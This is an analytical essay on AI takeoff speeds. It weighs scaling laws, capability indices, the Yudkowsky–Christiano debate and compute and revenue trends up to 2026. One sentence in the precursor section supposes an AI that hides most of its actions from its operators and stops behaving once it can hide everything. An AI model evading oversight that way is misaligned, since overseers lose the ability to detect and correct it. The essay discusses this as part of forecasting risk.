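# Whether AI capability inherits the smoothness of compute and investment trends

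## The argument from steady inputs, and what "smooth" means

Developers build modern AI systems using computing power ("compute"), data, researchers' labour, and the money that buys the rest. These inputs have grown fairly steadily since about 2010. The systems' capability, meaning what they can do on some stated test, has also grown, but people disagree about whether it must grow as steadily as the inputs or can increase in sudden jumps.

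*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) points out that if each new system is only slightly better than the last, developers can deal with misbehaving systems as they turn up and use slightly older systems to watch the newer ones. If one system is far better than everything before it, developers have to get its goals right the first time.

The case for an even pace has three premises and a conclusion:

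1. The inputs to AI grow steadily.
2. Developers produce capability from those inputs.
3. The relation between inputs and capability is itself smooth, so a little more input gives a little more capability.
4. Therefore capability grows steadily.

Premise 1 can be checked against the historical record. Premise 2 leaves out the effect of new ideas. A group that finds a better way to train models gets more capability out of the same chips, and such ideas may not come at a steady rate. A defender can answer that thousands of researchers produce thousands of small ideas, whose effects average out. That is plausible for small ideas but less so for a rare big one.

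The argument's main weakness is premise 3. In mathematics, a smooth function has no breaks or corners, but it can still be almost vertical in places. If "smooth" means only that, the conclusion does not follow. The argument also requires that a small increase in the inputs never makes a large difference to the output. Whether that is true depends heavily on which output we mean.

### Christiano's wider claim

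The argument is usually part of a broader view about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to enormous influence on the world. The best-known statement of that view is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Christiano argues against a picture in which one project builds the first really powerful system while the world around it still looks ordinary, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between.

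He predicts instead that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so the usual name for this view, "slow takeoff", describes it poorly.

Christiano's reasons appear at length in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, his chief critic, answers the essay passage by passage. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He thinks profit gives people a reason to build these earlier systems. If a project can raise some sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise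 half as much, train a system that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Developers also work directly on making AI useful, and Christiano expects a quantity that people work on directly to improve far more evenly than one that changes as a by-product.

In Christiano's account, competition keeps progress smooth, so the account could hold even if the supply of chips were erratic. It would fail, even with perfectly steady inputs, if a system slightly worse than the best one turned out to be worth very little. Yudkowsky disputes the account on this point, using the first nuclear reactor and the human brain as counterexamples. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

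### From money to the pace of research

The conclusion of the argument is about capability, but most people who care about it want to know about something further along, such as jobs, profits or the speed of science. Several conversions lie between the money and those results:

money → compute → loss → test score → length of task → usefulness → share of work automated → pace of research

Money buys chips and the electricity to run them. Much of that compute goes into pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the model's average error in those predictions. Models with a lower loss tend to score higher on tests, and models that score higher tend to finish longer tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Longer tasks are worth more, in work or in money, to whoever wants them done, and "usefulness" here means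 that worth. If models are useful enough, employers give them some of the work. When that work is AI research, the research may speed up.

This last quantity feeds back into the early ones, because faster research yields better algorithms, which make each unit of compute go further. Researchers call training compute multiplied by that gain "effective compute". Post-training (later training that shapes a pretrained model) and elicitation (better prompts, tools or longer reasoning with a finished model) can also raise a test score without changing the pretraining loss, so a sudden rise in scores does not prove that the link from compute to loss has failed.

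Steepness multiplies along the chain. If a 1% rise in one quantity raises the next by 2%, and each 1% rise in that raises a third by 3%, then a 1% rise in the first raises the third by about 6%. A single steep link can make every later quantity change abruptly, unless a flat link follows and damps the change. So the only way to test premise 3 is to examine each link separately.

### The scaling law for loss

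The link from compute to loss is the one with a well-established formula. Researchers call it a scaling law, and in its simplest form it reads:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

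If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left, so a hundredfold increase removes about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

These returns are poor but very regular. If compute grows by the same factor g every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same proportion every year, since each year multiplies it by g^(−α). A little extra compute never produces a sudden large drop in loss. For this link, premise 3 holds in the strong sense that the argument needs, at least over the range where the formula is accurate. But the formula contains no term for any skill, so nobody can work out from an 11% cut in the reducible loss whether a model will have learned to do long division.

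### Jumps, trend breaks and fast growth

People who call progress "discontinuous" may mean different things, such as a jump or a trend break. Suppose an index of capability has risen by 10 points a year for several years. In a jump, one release adds 30 points at once and the index then goes back to rising by 10 a year, so it stays 30 points above its old line. In a trend break, the index starts rising by 20 points a year and continues at that rate, so its distance from the old line grows every year. The two can also occur together.

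Growth can be fast without departing from the earlier trend if that trend was already steep. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of GANs, a type of image generator. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No project in between leapt far ahead, and each paper improved slightly on the last and used more compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Tom Davidson, whose model that essay discusses, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That progress would be continuous, but it would leave very little time to adjust.

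A standard measure of a jump's size, from the research group AI Impacts, is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that arrive in one step. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and only 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

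The method also includes a rule for trend breaks. After one surprising advance, the researchers still expect the old rate; after two in a row, they accept the faster rate as the new trend. The rule reflects the difficulty of telling from a single point above the trend line whether it is a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology that clearly moved some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 53 smaller or less clear cases. AI Impacts searched for abrupt changes, so the list cannot show how common they are. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), the group judges jumps of more than about ten years of progress to be rare on measures that people care about.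 It excludes the first appearance of a thing, when a count goes from zero to one and the jump is infinite by definition. Its example from AI is a small jump in the strength of chess programs in 2007, worth a little over five years of progress.

### The choice of vertical scale

To measure a jump, a researcher has to extend the earlier trend, and the shape of that trend depends on the vertical axis. In the example of 600 and 800 units, the jump is about 95 years if the researcher treats past growth as 2 units a year, and about 81 years if they treat it as a third of a percent a year. The gap can be far wider for a quantity that doubles every year, which curves sharply upwards on an ordinary axis but is straight on a logarithmic one. An analyst who is free enough to choose the scale can straighten any series that only ever rises, or bend a straight one. As Yudkowsky says, one can always call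 some step of a process continuous. A claim of smoothness therefore means little until someone names a scale and gives a reason to care about it.

The most systematic attempt at a general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research institute Epoch AI. Single tests make poor long-run scales, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join many tests into one. The approach resembles item response theory, which, Epoch AI explains, began in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark (a standard test) b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which is unrelated to the α of the scaling law. The predicted score is

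score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. So a developer whose models gained one unit of capability every year would see the score rise by 23 points in one year and by 7 two years later.

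Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, while Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the published index.

The results give the argument from steady inputs some support. The fitting procedure used no dates or compute figures, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, and capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. At that rate, AI Impacts' classes are too coarse for AI. A ten-year jump would be 5.5 units in one release, about five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so jumps in AI are better measured in months.

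The units are evenly spaced because the method assumes an S-curve. A different curve would space the models differently, and the trend might look less straight. A single number also doesn't fully capture capability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The method is also unreliable at detecting trend breaks. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, Ho and colleagues could usually detect the change within two or three months, but when nothing had changed, they still got a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

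Even if ECI is a fair scale, Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in it. A case in point is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, as estimated by the evaluation group METR. Ho and colleagues found that it grows exponentially with their capability score:

time horizon = exp(3.69·C_m − 4.58)

We can now roughly compare the effects of a tenfold increase in compute on three scales. It cuts the reducible loss by 11%, with α = 0.05 as before. It adds about 0.39 units of capability, using the average slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Llama models. By the formula above, that gain multiplies task length by about four, though the slopes for the separate families give anything from about three to more than five. The size of this increase would be hard to guess from the 11% cut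 in loss.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests and models connect the internal data with the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores. To look for a trend break, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its successive best models and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which recent model Anthropic took as the turning point. Anthropic wrote that its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the new model look stronger or weaker.

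Which scale to use depends on the purpose. An employer who pays for finished work may look at the length of tasks a model can complete, while someone who studies training methods may look at the loss. A safety team may care only about the level at which a model can first do a particular dangerous thing. The scale hardly matters when measuring how many months ahead a developer is. If one company reaches a given level in March and its nearest rival reaches it in July, the lead is four months on any scale.

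## The first nuclear reactor and the human brain

Yudkowsky's two main counterexamples to the third premise come from outside AI. One is Chicago Pile-1, the reactor in which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. The other is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that in both cases a small change in the ingredients had an enormous effect.

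### The multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom can split and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Many neutrons split nothing, because they escape from the pile or some other material absorbs them. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains that adding uranium raises k, because each neutron then has more chances to hit an atom before it leaves the pile.

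Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the pile has a steady source. Suppose the source adds one neutron per generation, a generation being one round of splitting. That neutron leads to k neutrons in the next round, k² in the round after, and so on. If k is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1−k)

So the pile amplifies its source by a fixed factor, and the output settles at a steady level. The factor is 10 when k = 0.9, 100 when k = 0.99 and 1,000 when k = 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises k by less than 1% but multiplies the output by ten. For very small changes, the percentage rise in output is k/(1−k) times the percentage rise in k. This multiple is 1 when k = 0.5, 9 when k = 0.9 and 999 when k = 0.999, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1.

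The formula no longer applies above 1. Each generation is larger than the one before, so the reaction keeps growing even without the source.

Piles just below and just above criticality take time to diverge. In his 2021 debate with Christiano over AI that improves AI, Yudkowsky points to the huge gap in behaviour between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001. But after 1,000 generations, the first pile has amplified its source about 630 times and the second about 1,700 times, which is not a dramatic difference. After 10,000 generations, the figures are about 1,000 and 22 million. How abrupt the crossing looks therefore depends on how long each generation lasts and how long the pile is observed.

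### How Fermi's team predicted the crossing

The team built the pile from layers of graphite about four inches thick, with lumps of uranium embedded in them. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The readings in Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, include these:

| Layers | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
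|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | |

The builders added layers that were much the same each time. Going from 15 layers to 36 multiplied the pile's activity by 11. The next 18 layers multiplied it by 26, and after three more the activity could no longer settle at a steady level.

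The right-hand column allowed a forecast. Fermi knew from theory that if the lattice of uranium and graphite would only just sustain a reaction at infinite size, the activity at the centre, A, would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would stay constant. With a better lattice, R²/A would fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the size where A became infinite. The measured values fell steadily towards zero at about layer 56. The pile's progress thus looks explosive when A is plotted but fairly even when R²/A is plotted. Here the choice of axis was not arbitrary, because theory supplied both the scale and the point on it at which the pile's behaviour would change.

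Even so, the forecast became accurate only near the end. A straight line through the values at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero near layer 50. A line through layers 45 and 51 reaches it at layer 54, and one through layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56. The early errors were in the safe direction, since the predicted crossing came too soon.

Forecasts from before construction were rougher. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalls that the physicists first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction, which gave them estimates of k for each type of lattice. But according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concludes in his report that the earlier values of k were probably too low by 0.003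 or 0.004, an error that matters a good deal close to a threshold.

On 2 December the team pulled out the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, in stages. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the final pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every minute or two until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi later wrote that "the event was not spectacular". The power had reached half a watt, and k was about 1.0006 with the cadmium fully out.

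The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission come out late, and the reaction could not keep going without them. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, roughly a thousand times as fast. Operators can therefore have plenty of time to react after a pile crosses the threshold, or almost none, and the value of k alone does not determine which.

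The pile is a sound counterexample to the general rule that steady inputs give steady outputs. It also shows that an abrupt change can be foreseen. Fermi could foresee this one because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky points out that someone who only extrapolated from past neutron counts would have been in serious danger. He adds that nobody has a comparable understanding of how thinking improves with better algorithms or more resources, and says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* goes further and expresses doubt that criticality carries over to AI research, which has no obvious equivalent of the neutrons that a pile loses.

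### Chimpanzees and humans

No one has a multiplication factor or a table of readings for the evolution of the brain. The claim rests instead on the observation that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* offers a more concrete comparison from primate evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had unremarkable results, but the second came with language, mathematics and spaceships. The second was also quick by evolutionary standards. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's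 history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that human intelligence is general. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also handle nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. He infers that a small change to some possible mind designs can make an animal competent in a far wider range of subjects.

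The brain example is much less exact than the pile example. Nobody has measured the 95% or the 10%, and it is unclear what the units would be. AI Impacts also questions whether the difference lies in individual brains. People may owe their success mainly to language and other ways of sharing discoveries, which make a group far more capable than any of its members. In that case, the threshold may have been in how much one generation could pass on to the next, and individual intelligence may have changed only modestly.

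Yudkowsky's own writing partly supports this reading. He counts written language and science among the thresholds at which returns begin to compound, and he notes that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Much of humanity's impact on the world therefore came long after the change in the brain. Early humans look rather like a pile with k slightly above 1, where crossing 1 makes little difference at first but an enormous difference many generations later. An observer at the time would have struggled to tell that anything important had happened.

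### A precursor with 95% of the technology

Yudkowsky uses these cases to attack Christiano's claim that the slightly worse AI that comes first would already transform the world. He grants that there will be a precursor, but argues that it can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. There was a nearly critical pile an hour before the critical one, but earlier nuclear experiments had given little net power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than it did.

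One of his reasons is that a small addition to existing ideas can produce a large gain in performance. New techniques were only a small share of those used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Another reason is that the effect of a gain in ability can depend on thresholds in the world around the system. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators still has reason to behave, because they would probably catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A gain in ability may also make little difference. If approval takes years, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day brings it to patients hardly any sooner.

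The atomic bomb fits the objection better than the reactor does. The first reactor ran at only half a watt, but Smyth explains that the bomb designers could not set off a small explosion as an experiment, because there is no explosion below a certain mass of material.

Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker, because a firm's income can rise steeply while its usefulness improves gradually. He doubts that any company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much, and he makes a similar point about Bitcoin. But nearly all customers may choose the best shop even when the second-best is almost as good, so the second-best earns very little even though shoppers would lose little by using it.

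The objection is logically sound. Yudkowsky says he is only describing cases in which the premise holds and the conclusion fails, and a single such case shows that the conclusion does not follow. The objection does not establish how common these cases are, and it may miss what Christiano means. In the exchange, Christiano says he has no strong view about precursors that contain 90% of the technology. His claim is about what systems can do: if some AI could improve itself to a dangerous level in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month. A pile with k = 0.999 contains nearly all the technology of a critical pile, but it cannot do the same thing more slowly, since it never sustains a reaction. The two men disagree about whether AI's precursors will be like that pile or will be slower versions of the later system.

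### Christiano's reply about selection

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee case by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees survive and reproduce without doing science or accumulating much culture, so selection had done little to improve those abilities, and simple changes that would greatly improve them could remain unused for a long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has never had a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions because the company had neglected something obvious.

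AI developers do want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early, while the systems are still weak and the changes bring only modest gains. AI Impacts takes this to imply that a designer aiming for human-like success could have built an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable. It reasons similarly about size, arguing that if adding hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

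This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee case less weight, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives it less weight for this reason. If Christiano is right about how progress works, one would expect a rapid change in an ability that nobody was selecting for. But the reply doesn't show that usefulness will improve evenly when people do aim at it. The small-brained, human-like animal is hypothetical, so nobody can check how capable it would have been.

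Christiano makes clear that the reply also depends on heavy investment. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to a shift from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and estimates that it amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects powerful AI to emerge from an industry that has already spent so much that cheap, large improvements are hard to find. If total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, he says, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people avoid using AI in research for some unrelated reason and then one day change their minds.

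### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky concedes that generality should follow a somewhat different curve when people are aiming for it, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, may pass through more useful intermediate stages than evolution did. But he denies that this makes smoothness the natural assumption. Christiano has given a reason why the human case might not apply, but he has not worked out what curve would replace it.

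Yudkowsky thinks the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible. Evolution reached humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to an ape's way of life, so some small change must bring a very wide range of abilities, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. That is a reasonable inference about what is possible, but it does not establish whether AI developers will find such a change all at once or first pass through weaker versions that they can sell.

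Yudkowsky's other answer is that a field can be large and well funded while the decisive prototype appears in a neglected part of it. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first pile was a tiny part of all military research. He borrows the word "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel for facts that people could discover but few believe in. He argues that Christiano's account requires there to be no such secrets left on the path to powerful AI, so that nobody can put a billion dollars into the right approach before anyone else has put in a hundred million.

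This is a stronger challenge than the chimpanzee comparison because it questions the condition on which Christiano's reply depends. Whether that condition holds is a question of fact that could go either way. Yudkowsky allows that AI might develop through dozens of competitors each adding small innovations, as in chip manufacturing. He thinks this pattern is unusual in the history of technology, and expects abrupt and fatal behaviour from AI even if it occurs.

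### Payoff thresholds

Christiano's reply is about what developers aim for. AI Impacts gives another reply, about how much they are willing to spend, which applies even where usefulness does jump at a threshold. The group imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, and that extra speed otherwise matters little. Existing guns fire at 100 metres per second. A maker who could sell the faster gun for a hundred times the price would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to produce it. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so neither the maker nor the buyer would gain very much at first.

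The gain then grows as costs fall. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth 1, the faster gun is worth 100, and the cost of producing the faster gun falls by 10% a year. Makers start producing it when the cost drops to about 100, when there is almost nothing to gain. After one year the cost is 90 and the gain is 10, and after two years the cost is 81 and the gain is 19. Value for money improves gradually, even though the speed of the best gun goes from 100 to 500 metres per second in one step.

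This argument therefore gives a reason to expect smooth progress in what people get for their money, but jumps in technical performance, because makers have little reason to build intermediate guns of 200, 300 or 400 metres per second. AI Impacts says the argument is theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The one supporting case it gives is nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not, or at least not obviously, in cost-effectiveness.

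The argument works only if makers know about the threshold in advance and have to spend heavily to reach it. Someone who finds a cheap way to make the faster gun pays perhaps 5 for something worth 100, and the jump in value is real. Yudkowsky's "secrets" would be examples. The argument also covers only the costs and benefits to the people who make and buy the gun. The people the gun is aimed at pay none of the development cost, and the effect on them is as sudden as the increase in speed.

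## Compute and spending from 2010 to 2026

The argument's first premise is that the inputs to AI grow steadily. How well this holds depends on whether "compute" means the amount used in one training run, the machines available to one company, or all the AI chips in the world.

The data on training runs are good. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. This is roughly the rate one would expect from trends in spending and chip price-performance. The cost of a leading run grows about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, which together imply compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

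Data on total chip sales cover a shorter period. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* start in 2022 for Nvidia, the largest maker, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the others. Any claim that inputs have grown steadily since 2010 therefore rests mainly on estimates for individual models. Researchers count chips in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million of these by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year.

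Most of the money comes from a few cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
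| OpenAI's computing power | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | about 6×, then 2.5× | 2023, then since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the four cloud companies | 1.84× | year to third quarter of 2026 |

Only one row shows a clear change of pace, and it follows the release of ChatGPT.

### Spending after ChatGPT

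OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its revenue was $28 million that year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and reached a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023. Other companies rushed to buy chips. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year.

This was a jump in chip supply. Sales grew sixfold in a year when 2.5-fold growth would have been normal, which left them 2.4 times higher than they would otherwise have been, a gain of nearly a year's normal growth. The normal rate here is the one from after the surge, because the chip figures barely reach back before it. For the same reason, the figures can't show whether the growth rate was higher after 2023 than before 2022.

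An analyst could easily have missed the jump in sales growth, because a single rate fitted to several years hides it. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports one trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, with growth of 3.3 times a year. Sales grew by a factor of 6 in one year and 2.5 in each of the other two, which multiplies to 37.5 over the three years and averages about 3.3 a year.

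Epoch AI describes the growth of the largest training runs since 2020 with a single rate, so that growth doesn't appear to have sped up after ChatGPT. The chips bought in the surge were also used to train smaller developers' models, to serve customers, and for purposes such as recommending videos. Even at the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total.

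### Revenue and borrowing in 2026

The second episode began with revenue. You and Bye add OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to Anthropic's, so that customers who move from one to the other don't count as growth. The total rose 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, an annual pace of 7.5-fold. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

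The change looks smaller when measured in months. At the 2025 pace, going from $30 billion to $105 billion would have taken a little under ten months, but it took about seven and a half. The two companies were therefore about two months ahead of their earlier trend.

The lead has since shrunk. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion, according to the stock-market filing cited in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds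 at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. The two run rates add up to about $130 billion, which is roughly six weeks ahead of the 2025 pace.

The pattern is stronger for Anthropic alone. Its run rate grew ninefold in 2025, to about $9 billion, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had passed $47 billion in May. That put it four to five months ahead of its 2025 pace, but the lead had shrunk to about two months by the end of October. All these figures are rough. For instance, OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud companies, while Anthropic counts the full price. Still, the figures look more like a small jump on a very steep trend than a lasting trend break.

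Anthropic's spending on compute rose in response, though less sharply than its revenue growth would suggest. It spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a long-run growth rate of four times a year, so the year-on-year increase was close to the trend. Sacra's figures imply that spending accelerated within 2026, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third.

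Between January and July, the cloud companies raised their spending plans for 2026 from at least $640 billion to $720–745 billion. Their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier, compared with usual growth of about 70%, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about twelve times higher. Capital spending in 2026 is therefore growing slightly faster than its earlier trend, and it would take another year or two at the new pace to show that the trend has broken.

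In November 2025, Anthropic had a revenue run rate below $9 billion and announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue took off. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease, and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it did not back, which would be repaid last. Another $15.2 billion went into five data centres, with Google as the guarantor.

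Investors respond both to capabilities that someone has already shown and to capabilities they expect. This helps keep spending smooth, since companies can build before the income arrives. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895 billion, most of them for compute and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September, and about half is due after 2030.

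### What slows a surge

Machines arrive long after a company signs the contract for them. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build and costs about $38 billion up front. It also needs a large grid connection, which few sites have. Anthropic's partners saved time by working with several developers who already had sites with power, so construction could go ahead in parallel.

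Compute was in short supply throughout 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

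When the supply of compute can't keep up with a surge in spending, some of the money goes to higher prices. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting an AI chip had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months early in 2026. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which it said costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Its computing power therefore probably grew more slowly in 2026 than its spending.

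Accumulation also smooths the total. Each quarter's chips add to those already in use, so a surge in sales raises the total stock by a smaller percentage than it raises sales. Shipments of particular chips and the capacity of individual data centres grow much less smoothly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because the newer chips were more powerful. It also reports that the largest single data centre grew from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June. Such jumps have less effect on the world total, which is many millions of H100 equivalents.

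### Sudden falls

Spending could drop faster than it can rise. The four cloud companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter the figure was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Investors have noticed the decline. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Further growth in spending will depend more on borrowing, and lenders could decide to lend less.

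Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right while revenue is growing several-fold a year, but the guarantees are less reassuring in a downturn. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion while probably also losing chip orders.

Existing machines would keep running even if orders collapsed. About two thirds of the 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 were new that year. If sales had stayed at the 2025 rate, growth in the stock would have slowed to about 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

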